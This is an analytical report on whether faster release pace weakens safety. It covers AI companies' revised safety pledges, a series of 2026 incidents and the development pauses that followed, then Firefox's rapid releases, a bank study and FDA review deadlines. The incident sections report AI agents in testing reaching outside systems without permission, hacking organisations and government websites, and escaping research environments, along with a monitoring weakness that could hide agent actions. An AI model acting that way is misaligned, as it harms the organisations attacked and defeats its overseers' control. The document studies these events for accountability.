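Anthropic's pledge to pause was part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, replaced the pledge with regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals, and recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's chief executive and board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The company also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

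Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, explains his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by governments. Karnofsky thinks the company could have achieved this in that time only by pausing development, possibly for years. He expects competitors would have carried on, and that some would have welcomed the opportunity.

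Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a similar reason in an interview quoted by Futurism. He said stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's other main argument is that the pledge distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could halt the business. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He also credits the old policy with getting many teams to cooperate on making the models harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. He thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

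Many critics accept part of this reasoning but say Anthropic broke its word. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another says people made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what, and points out that the policy always allowed for revision and for the possibility that competitors would not follow.

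The old policy did have an exception for competition, but a narrower one, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protection had passed a threshold or was about to, because the added risk from Anthropic would then be small. Mowshowitz objects that the new policy lets Anthropic cross the threshold first, but he thinks withdrawing the promise openly is more honest than quietly breaking it later.

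Mowshowitz's objection seems sound. An exception for when a competitor has already created the danger is much weaker grounds for proceeding than a general judgement that pausing alone would not help. But Karnofsky's worry about distorted assessments deserves weight, because any company with such a pledge would have the incentive he describes.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pledges to pause, according to the institute's reviewers. The four companies' governance grades range from B to D+, so differences in culture are a poor explanation for a step they all took. Competition, the reason Kaplan gave, is a better explanation. Pressure to move fast may therefore affect safety by leading companies to weaken their promises as well as break them.

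### What changed promises do to a lapse count

A company's measured lapse rate can fall while its conduct worsens if it withdraws some of its promises. Suppose a company makes 4 releases in a slow year and breaks a promise at one of them (25%). The next year it makes 10 releases, and its conduct worsens enough to break the old promises at four of them (40%). But it has withdrawn the promises behind two of those four lapses, so only two count. Its measured lapse rate falls to 20%, and faster release appears to have made it more careful.

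xAI has already removed its limit on dishonesty. xAI (2026) published a new framework on June 30 with no MASK threshold and no other numerical limit on deployment. The company now releases a model if it judges the risks "acceptable" after weighing all the evidence. The new framework covers more kinds of risk and sets out a fuller assessment process, so it is not weaker in every respect. But a model that scored 71.9% today would no longer breach a published number.

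Revising a safety policy just before a launch can turn what would have been a lapse into compliance, so an analyst needs to check each release against the version in force a month or two earlier as well as the current one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026. One is dated May 14, 2025, about a week before the launch of Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger the company's third level of protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from the day of that launch, accused the company of weakening its promises.

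To compare releases over several years, the analyst could check each one against a fixed list of promises, including any that the company later withdrew. For example, new xAI models would still have to score below 50% on MASK. This works only while the company publishes the relevant results, and the June framework no longer names MASK as a test xAI will use.

Anthropic's pledge to pause is harder to handle this way, because it depended on the company's own judgement that a model had crossed a threshold. If Anthropic had given in to the pressure Karnofsky describes, the public would have seen no lapse, only a model rated below the threshold. Removing the pledge could therefore make Anthropic's risk reports more candid and the company less likely to pause. Neither change would appear in the lapse count, so withdrawn promises need a separate list.

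### How far four companies can settle the question

Pace alone cannot explain the differences between these companies. xAI released no faster than OpenAI in 2025 but knowingly shipped a model that exceeded its own published limit, while Anthropic released often without a comparable breach. The governance grades of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI roughly match a ranking of the companies by conduct. But four companies can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a rough match could occur by chance, and anyone who ranks their conduct after seeing the grades could adjust the ranking to fit.

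Other differences could also produce this pattern. xAI is younger than the other three and seems to have had few safety staff, so it may have lacked experience and people rather than concern for safety. If so, hiring more staff might fix the problem without changing the company's priorities. Google is a much larger business, where the people who test a model may not control when a product team releases it. These explanations call for different remedies, and it is rarely possible to tell from public documents which is correct.

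The comparisons also don't rule out an effect of release pace, since Google's two disputed launches came after short gaps. To estimate the effect of culture separately, an analyst would need a company whose governance changed while its release pace stayed the same. For example, if xAI gave a safety officer the power to block releases and kept releasing models at the same rate, a fall in its lapses, measured against a fixed list of promises, would be better evidence than any comparison with Anthropic.

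## The 2026 agent incidents and the pauses that followed

Any effect of release pace on safety would be easier to detect if a developer slowed down while everything else about it stayed the same. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work after AI agents under test (models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) had reached outside systems without permission. But reporters, regulators and the companies themselves also began looking much harder for such incidents that summer, and OpenAI paused because of the incidents. Comparing incident counts before and after a pause is therefore a poor test of whether a slower pace is safer.

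### When the incidents happened and when they became public

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the July intrusion on the 16th, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion and announced its role two days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

Other developers then disclosed their own cases, most of which appear in a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta blamed its case on a misconfiguration in tests by Irregular, a security startup. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, but only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026)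 reports a fourth case at Anthropic, and *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports a later disclosure by the company.

| Incident | Happened | Developer learned of it | Became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | During its review of test runs | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | – | 18 September | Google, after a press inquiry |
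| OpenAI: Australian government websites | June | – | By 16 November | Cited in California's lawsuit |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Meta: one company | – | – | 5 August | Meta |
| Anthropic: fourth case | – | – | By 10 September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: internet access by a research model | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |
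| Anthropic: government websites | – | – | By 10 October | Anthropic |

A dash marks a date missing from the news reports. The Australian case may have become public before California cited it. The table omits an attempted hack of a Canadian government website because Transluce, the research lab that described it in September, does not confidently attribute it to OpenAI.

### How disclosure dates create a summer surge

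KTVU's timeline lists five incidents between 21 July and 28 September and none before, so a reader could easily conclude that AI agents suddenly got out of control that summer.

The eight cases in the table also seem to surge if we sort them by the month they became public, with none in April, May or June, two in July, one in August and three in September. The surge disappears if we sort them by the month they began. Of the five cases with known start dates, one began in each of April, May, June, July and September.

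Disclosure delays varied widely. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it three days after the attack ended, while the Google incidents weren't disclosed for at least 110 days. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, keeps a ledger of 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The typical delay is probably longer, because the ledger can't include incidents that are still undisclosed.

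The disclosures cluster because the companies began searching their logs at about the same time. Anthropic announced its first three cases nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A search like this would produce a burst of disclosures even if the incidents had occurred at a steady rate for a year.

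The true rate may also have risen. OpenAI dates the behaviour behind the July attack to May, and newer models are better at getting around restrictions. But five dated cases are too few to show a trend, and the companies may have searched their recent logs more thoroughly than their old ones.

Anthropic's review is the most useful of these disclosures because it gives the total number of runs. Three organisations were hacked in 141,000 runs, or one for every 47,000. Another company's failure had given Anthropic a reason to look, much as Enron's collapse did for the new auditors of Arthur Andersen's clients. OpenAI has admitted 80 or more losses of control without giving a total number of runs, and losing control of an agent is a broader category than hacking an organisation.

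### Which incidents breached a published commitment

Most of these incidents were security failures rather than lapses. News reports do not identify a published promise that Anthropic, Google or Meta broke when its models reached outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that staff had accidentally given Anthropic's models internet access, so the models did not have to escape. That was a serious mistake, but a company can make it without violating its safety framework.

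OpenAI's case is closer to a lapse. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company made deceptive promises about safety and security, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His complaint cites the Hugging Face attack and the Australian websites, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports, so both count as alleged lapses.

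OpenAI could also breach a commitment in how it responds to an incident. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents, so a slow response could be a lapse even if the incident was not. To establish such a lapse, an analyst would have to compare the framework's wording with the dates when OpenAI's staff first noticed something wrong.

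None of these cases belongs in a count of lapses per release, because the agents were in testing or training, and some were prototypes that OpenAI had never released. They should be counted per test or training run. The relevant pace is how fast a company develops models, which can change even if its release schedule doesn't.

### Whether haste led to the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had time to prevent the attack. The behaviour that led to it emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Both articles are based on OpenAI's own technical report.

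We would expect missed warnings from a hurried team with too many runs to watch. But a team that regarded misbehaviour in tests as normal might have ignored the same warnings even with plenty of time. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator would need to know who saw the warnings and what else those people were working on.

The independent investigation leaves this unresolved because it did not cover the earlier weeks, when staff could have acted on the warnings. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

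Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He treats culture and pace as a single cause, as Robinson did when he resigned. A court may not need to separate them, but they have different remedies. A slower schedule would do much more for a team that lacks time to read its alerts than for one that doesn't take them seriously.

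### What the companies paused and what they resumed

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks, often by acting as an agent. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in its upcoming Astra model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout.

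Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. But on 31 August, in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had taken narrower measures, halting outside cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

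OpenAI began another pause on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause covered training and internal use of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws these agents had used before it resumed work on 1 October. It did not announce the restart until 23 October.

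On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic announced its largest delay at the end of November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of data. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

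These pauses did not simply slow releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing its first pause, because it had already trained the model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about 75 days later, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. The previous gap between releases was about 60 days. Holding back GPT-6.1 probably accounts for part of the increase, but OpenAI resumed training only three days after announcing that decision. The pace of training, slow in August and fast in October, did not match the pace of releases.

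Even with its delay, Anthropic may also be improving its models faster than it did the year before. In November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, progress that took six months in late 2025 would take three months, or four and a half with a six-week delay.

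### Why incidents seem to fall after a pause

OpenAI's pauses followed its incidents, so its slow weeks came directly after some of its worst ones. In a table of monthly totals, September 2026 would contain both an incident and most of an 11-day pause, which would make slow months look dangerous. This is reverse causation, in which the outcome influences the supposed cause, and it is easy to miss in monthly totals because they don't show the order of events.

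Anthropic's November delay partly avoids the problem. Amodei wrote that it was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post). But Anthropic had been disclosing incidents since July, and these may well have influenced its decision. The delay also applies only to pretraining, while the known incidents occurred when models acted as agents. Agents built on Anthropic's existing models can keep running at full speed until January, so a steady number of incidents would not show that the delay had failed.

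Comparing the weeks just before a pause with the weeks after it creates the opposite error. Suppose a company averages two incidents a month, its conduct never changes, and its incidents are independent of one another. It will have five or more in about one month in 19, so four such companies would have two or three months like that a year between them. If a company pauses after every such month, it can expect two incidents the following month, at least 60% fewer, even if the pause has no effect. An unusually bad month is partly bad luck, so the next month is usually better, which statisticians call regression to the mean. To correct for it, an analyst would have to compare the fall after a pause with the fall after an equally bad month when a company did not pause.

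Agents also cannot break into anything while they are paused. Two weeks without an incident in August would therefore show only that OpenAI ran fewer agents, which is an effect of volume rather than release cadence.

During the pauses, OpenAI also hardened its research environments, expanded monitoring and cut off internet access. Restricting access should reduce incidents at any release pace, while better monitoring should increase the share that OpenAI detects. Recorded incidents could therefore rise even if actual incidents fell. For example, if actual incidents fell from 10 to 6 while the detection rate rose from 30% to 70%, recorded incidents would rise from 3 to about 4.

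Staff and rules changed at the same time. By August, OpenAI had lost Johannes Heidecke, its previous head of safety systems, and several other senior staff. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so conduct that counted as a lapse before the pauses might not count afterwards. Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, as RogerDearnaley points out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Any later improvement could come from those researchers rather than from the six weeks.

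Because incidents are disclosed slowly, the most recent months look safest. On 1 December, an incident from after OpenAI's restart could be at most 61 days old, less than the median disclosure delay of 70 days in Manifold's ledger. If that delay still holds, most incidents from October and November were not yet public. An apparently quiet autumn would therefore be no evidence that the September pause had worked.

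### What data from the restart would help

The most useful figure would be the number of incidents per run, with each incident dated by when it happened. Suppose OpenAI did 100,000 agent runs in the month before a pause, and 10 of them reached outside systems. In the month after the restart, it did 50,000 runs, and 4 reached outside systems. The count would have fallen by 60%, but the rate by only 20%, from 0.10 to 0.08 per thousand runs.

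OpenAI would also need to search both periods equally well. It could run its new monitoring software over its old logs, if they contain enough detail. Someone outside the company should check the results. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

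Even a fair comparison of incident rates could not separate the effect of the slower pace from that of the new safeguards, because both began at the same time. OpenAI could separate them by giving every research team the same safeguards but letting some return to full speed a month before others. If the faster teams then had more incidents per run, the safeguards could not explain the difference. OpenAI would have to choose the teams at random, because it would otherwise probably hold back the ones with the most dangerous models.

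Incidents may be too rare for such a test to succeed within a month. Alerts are more common, and the July attack followed warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The company could publish how many alerts its monitors raised each week, how many runs each reviewer was assigned, and how long staff took to follow up. If reviewers left 5% of serious alerts unanswered in quiet weeks and 15% in busy ones, under the same safeguards, that would be much more direct evidence than any incident count so far that haste makes the work less safe.

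## Firefox's switch to six-week releases

OpenAI's pauses lasted only days or weeks, but Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser, made a lasting change in 2011, when it went from releasing a major version about once a year to releasing one every six weeks. Researchers have since compared Firefox's slow and fast periods using public records of bugs, crashes and tests. They found no clear rise in bugs, although testers ran far fewer different tests. But Mozilla changed much else about Firefox in the same months, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the faster schedule.

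### The old schedule and the new one

Under the old process, Mozilla put each major version through a long series of trial versions before launch, then issued minor updates, mostly bug fixes. It supported several major versions at once. Firefox 4 came out in March 2011, fourteen months after Firefox 3.6. Mozilla's chair wrote in *rapid release process* (Baker, 2011) that finished features had sometimes waited nearly a year to reach users.

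Khomh, Adams and colleagues describe the new process in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (2015). New code entered a channel called Nightly, which had about 100,000 users. Every six weeks it could move on, first to Aurora, then to Beta and finally to the public version, so each version spent at least 18 weeks in preparation even though a new one came out every six weeks. Each channel had about ten times as many users as the one before. If a feature needed more work, Mozilla switched it off and held it for the next release.

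Mozilla made the change partly because it was losing users to Google's Chrome, which already released new versions rapidly. Johnathan Nightingale, Mozilla's director of Firefox engineering, also argued that small, frequent releases improve quality. He said engineers now removed code they didn't fully understand from a release, because it could go into the next one. Baker acknowledged that some companies found such frequent changes hard to manage, and that add-ons (extra features written by outsiders) had compatibility problems.

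### Bugs and crashes before and after

Khomh and colleagues compared Firefox 3.6 and 4 with Firefox 5 to 9, including minor updates, using versions from January 2010 to December 2011. They counted the bug reports linked to crashes for each version and divided that count by the number of days until the next version, because people find more bugs in a version they use for longer.

| Measure | Old schedule | Six-week schedule |
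|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported per day after release | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Crashes per day | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Typical running time before a crash | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Share of bugs fixed after release | At least half in almost every version | Less than half in every version |
| Median time to fix a bug after release | 16 days | 6 days |

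If the schedule made no difference, gaps as large as those observed would arise by chance about 30% of the time for bugs and 73% for crashes. With so few versions, however, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Of the 25 "slow" versions in the data, 23 were minor updates that came out about every four weeks, more often than the six-week versions. The six-week versions drew about as many bug reports per day as these minor updates, even though the six-week versions also delivered new features. That is a better result for fast releases than a comparison with only Firefox 3.6 and 4 would show.

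The shorter time to fix a bug is weak evidence that developers worked faster, because it covers only the bugs they fixed. Suppose a version has five bugs that would take 4, 8, 16, 40 and 60 days to fix. The median is 16 days if developers fix all five, but 6 days if they fix only the two easiest, even if they work at the same speed. One Mozilla engineer told the researchers that something like this had happened, with harder bugs now pushed back to later releases.

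Finished fixes also took longer to reach users. *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) examined 72,114 Firefox bug reports and improvement requests. Under the six-week schedule, a resolved issue took a median of 50 days longer to enter a release. The paper's models suggest that Mozilla prioritised the backlog under the slower schedule and issues from the current cycle under the faster one. The 18 weeks in the channels may also have contributed to the delay. Mozilla could still release urgent security fixes outside the schedule.

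### Fewer testers and a narrower set of tests

If testers check less when releases speed up, quality could suffer without an immediate rise in bug reports. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2015), Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues looked for a drop in testing using Mozilla's database of mostly manual tests. The database recorded 312,502 runs of 1,547 test cases between 2006 and 2012, covering five major versions on the old schedule and nine on the new one. In a typical test, someone visited two websites and checked that the back and forward buttons worked.

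The median number of test runs a day rose from 51 to 127, but these runs repeated a much smaller set of tests. Testers ran almost 1,100 different tests on Firefox 4 and its updates, about 270 on Firefox 5, and about 100 on Firefox 12. The number of people testing fell from 6,010 for the versions on the old schedule to 105 for those on the new one. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contract testers to compensate.

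A Mozilla test engineer told the researchers that his team "had to cut the fat". The team concentrated on recent failures and risky features, and spent less time supporting older systems. He considered this focus a strength. He also said that without a large volunteer community, Mozilla often heard of problems only after release, when early users in effect became its testers.

The drop probably overstates how much testing Mozilla gave up. The company had automated many tests, including those for different languages, and the database did not capture all of this work. When Mäntylä and colleagues adjusted for the length of each cycle and the age of the project, the rise in test runs per day disappeared, but the new schedule still had fewer testers and fewer different tests per day. They concluded that shorter cycles alone did not explain the change in how Mozilla tested.

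A similar narrowing of testing could be more serious for an AI developer. When browser testers miss a fault, users' crashes often reveal it, but a model's dangerous ability may stay hidden until somebody misuses it.

### What else Mozilla changed

Firefox's switch would be close to an ideal within-firm comparison if only the release cycle had changed. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues wrote in the first version of their study, *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (2012), that Firefox "only modified its release cycle, but otherwise remained the same". For the 2015 version, they sent their findings to six Mozilla employees, and the two who replied gave a more complicated account.

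One engineer described Firefox 4 as a crisis because it had taken so long and been so painful to build. Mozilla responded by speeding up its releases and, around the same time, starting projects to reduce memory use, improve speed and prevent crashes, so its decision depended partly on the state of the product. The same engineer thought that changes in Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule, probably explained why the browser now crashed sooner after starting. The other engineer suspected problems with merging code from about 30 parallel projects, which could be a real drawback of the new process.

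The number of active developers also rose from an average of 145 a month to 227. It had been growing for years, so the switch probably did not cause all of the increase. The added developers may have prevented a rise in bugs that the faster schedule would otherwise have caused.

Firefox's users changed too. The 2012 study found that Firefox 4 took nine weeks after launch to account for half of crash reports, while Firefox 7 took only four. Faster updating puts more people on a new version early, which should increase the number of bugs they find. But Firefox was also losing users to Chrome, which should reduce that number. The researchers counted crashes per day rather than per user, so a fall in users could have hidden a rise in crashes per user.

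A browser that kept a slow schedule throughout would have been a useful comparison. If its crashes had fallen by a third between 2010 and 2011 while Firefox's stayed level, the six-week schedule might have cancelled out an improvement that other browsers had. Chrome could not serve as the comparison because it had released rapidly from the start.

### Security flaws in two editions of Firefox

Mozilla later created something closer to a comparison group when it began offering an extended-support edition alongside the rapid releases, starting with Firefox 10. Companies had complained that they could not test their own software against a new browser every six weeks. The extended-support edition kept the same features for 54 weeks and received only fixes. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared reported security flaws in the rapid versions with those in the matching extended-support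 versions. The two shared most of their code, which ruled out many other explanations for a difference.

The rapid-release versions did not have a higher rate of security flaws. Clark and colleagues suggest that attackers need time to learn new code, so software that keeps changing is a harder target. If so, fast releases may protect users even when the code is no better.

But this explanation also weakens the evidence that the new code was sound. If people need time to find flaws, they will have found a smaller share of those in recent code, which could therefore contain more flaws than older code even if similar numbers were reported. Firefox 10 was also developed on the six-week schedule, so the study compares frequent and infrequent updating of code that Mozilla had written at the same fast pace. It cannot show whether code written on a slower schedule would have been safer.

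*Rapid releases and security*, a blog post written from inside the project, describes some benefit to security reviewers. Reviews happened earlier and more consistently, and reviewers no longer faced twenty in one month. Developers also felt less pressure to rush unfinished features in before a deadline. GPT-4o's safety team had the opposite experience in 2024, when it faced a fixed launch date after a long gap between releases.

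### Fast and slow teams inside one bank

Firefox is a single project, so it cannot show how much the results depend on Mozilla. Kula, Rastogi and colleagues (2019), in *Releasing Fast and Slow*, studied 611 software teams at the Dutch bank ING, all of which were supposed to release quickly. They classed the 433 teams that released at least once every three weeks as fast and the other 178 as slow. They surveyed 461 employees and analysed delays and code quality where records were available.

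Fast teams missed their release dates more often than slow teams. Only 19% of fast teams met at least three-quarters of their release dates, compared with 32% of slow teams. Fast teams' median delay was shorter, at 6 days against 15, but longer relative to the release cycle. It was about 43% of a typical two-week fast cycle, compared with 36% of a typical six-week slow cycle.

Code in fast releases broke fewer coding rules, was less complex, and had a median test coverage of 68%, compared with 49% for slower releases. Developers said small changes were easier to review, but many also reported deadline pressure that led to workarounds and poor design choices. The study had no data on faults that customers experienced.

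Kula and colleagues warn that the fast teams may have had easier projects or looser security requirements. The fast group may also have looked better because, when measuring code quality, they grouped releases by the actual length of each cycle. A two-week release that ran into trouble and took four weeks therefore counted as slow.

ING also required a central department to test the security of every release, a safeguard that AI developers mostly lack. Teams said they often waited for these tests, and one employee complained that ING favoured security so heavily that it was "effectively killing off agility". When a team can't skip a test, a rushed schedule leads to delays instead of missing tests. ING's fast teams may therefore have often been late partly because the rule worked.

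### When smaller releases are safer

Nightingale's argument for frequent releases depends on each one being smaller, and Firefox's code offers some support for this. It grew by about 660,000 lines, or 16%, between versions 3.6 and 4. None of the next five versions changed its length by more than about 53,000 lines, or 1.1%. These are net figures, so they would not show if a version replaced a lot of old code with the same amount of new code. Individual edits also touched more files under the new schedule, which suggests that not every change became simpler.

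Suppose a company makes 120 changes to its software each year, and each has a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw. The effect of releasing more often depends on how many of these flaws the company's tests catch.

| Schedule | Changes per release | Flaws caught by tests | Expected missed flaws per release | Expected missed flaws per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 releases a year | 60 | 80% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
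| 12 releases, equally good tests | 10 | 80% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 12 releases, hurried tests | 10 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 12 releases, changes easier to check | 10 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Splitting the same work into more releases makes each release safer but leaves the yearly total of flaws unchanged, provided the tests are equally good. If the tests are hurried, the yearly total doubles even though each release is still three times as safe as before. A lower risk per release can therefore hide a harmful effect of speed. When releases get smaller, an analyst should also compare the number of flaws for the same amount of change.

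Broken promises may not follow this pattern. A developer that has promised a system card for every release must publish twelve cards for twelve releases, however small. Smaller models or updates may need shorter cards, but each is another document that can be late. A company can also decide to interpret a rule generously, as OpenAI apparently did with its risk tiers, and splitting its work into smaller releases would not change that decision. Firefox's bug record is more relevant to whether testers miss dangerous faults than to whether managers keep commitments.

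### Whether AI releases shrink as they speed up

AI releases become smaller only if their frequency increases by more than the rate of technical progress does. If a developer doubles both, each new model is as big a step as before but comes after half as much time. This is a realistic possibility, since METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier.

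A release can be a large change even when it comes soon after the previous one. Google's Deep Think update was a large step, though it came less than three months after Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a small step from GPT-5.

Small improvements between releases also add up. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could handle tasks about 17% longer than GPT-5 could. Five steps of that size would more than double the length. If testers kept relying on their original tests of GPT-5, each release would look like a minor update even as those tests became less relevant. Testers could avoid this if they compared each model with the last one they had fully tested, and repeated the full tests when the total change became too large.

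Mozilla could also keep its releases small by switching off an unfinished feature and releasing the rest on time. AI developers largely lack this option. They can withhold a tool or block certain requests, but they usually can't remove one ability from a trained model without changing the rest of it. If tests reveal a dangerous ability a week before launch, a developer may have to delay the whole model, which gives it a stronger reason than Mozilla had to accept a doubtful test result.

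## Drug approvals rushed before deadlines

Drug regulators also have to choose between accepting a doubtful result and delaying a whole product, and an approaching deadline or holiday often forces the choice. Drug approvals are a cleaner test of haste than Firefox because Mozilla sped up partly in response to trouble with Firefox 4, while the timing of a review deadline or public holiday doesn't depend on whether a drug is safe. If drugs approved just before such dates do more harm than others, haste is a plausible cause. Researchers have reported this pattern for legal deadlines in the United States and for year-ends and holidays, but officials at the US regulator dispute the finding about deadlines, and the evidence for year-ends and holidays is uneven.

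### Legal deadlines and later safety problems

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and set deadlines in return. The FDA had six months to review "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months to review the rest. Congress cut the longer deadline to ten months in 1997. The agency had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a drug's deadline had passed, the FDA had much less reason to hurry.

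Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Approvals had no such peak before the law set deadlines. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress moved the deadline. The deadlines almost certainly affected when the FDA made its decisions, because a peak caused by the review work itself would not have moved with the law.

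The researchers then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others, controlling for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. They also had 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons and received about 70% more safety alerts.

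An odds ratio of 3.27 means that if 5% of other drugs later received a black-box warning, about 15% of comparable drugs approved just before a deadline would. But both estimates are very imprecise. The published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

A rushed review could make a drug more harmful even if the FDA was right to approve it. Reviewers settle the drug's label, including the doses and the warnings about who should not take it, at the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by a government inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines encouraged them to rush this step. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less often once it had deadlines. It seemed to consult them least for drugs approved just before a deadline, though that difference was statistically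 significant in only one of two models.

### The FDA's objection

Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn had first reported the link in 2008, and FDA officials, including Clark Nardinelli, disputed it. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the longer 2012 study contains clear data errors and leaves out obvious confounders. After correcting the data and adding controls, they find that the link between deadlines and later safety problems is neither robust nor statistically significant.

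This objection is serious because a few errors can change the estimate substantially when the outcome is rare. Suppose 6 of 100 drugs approved just before a deadline later left the market, compared with 3 of 237 others. The odds ratio would be about 5. If two of those six had the wrong approval date and belonged in the other group, the odds ratio would fall to about 2.

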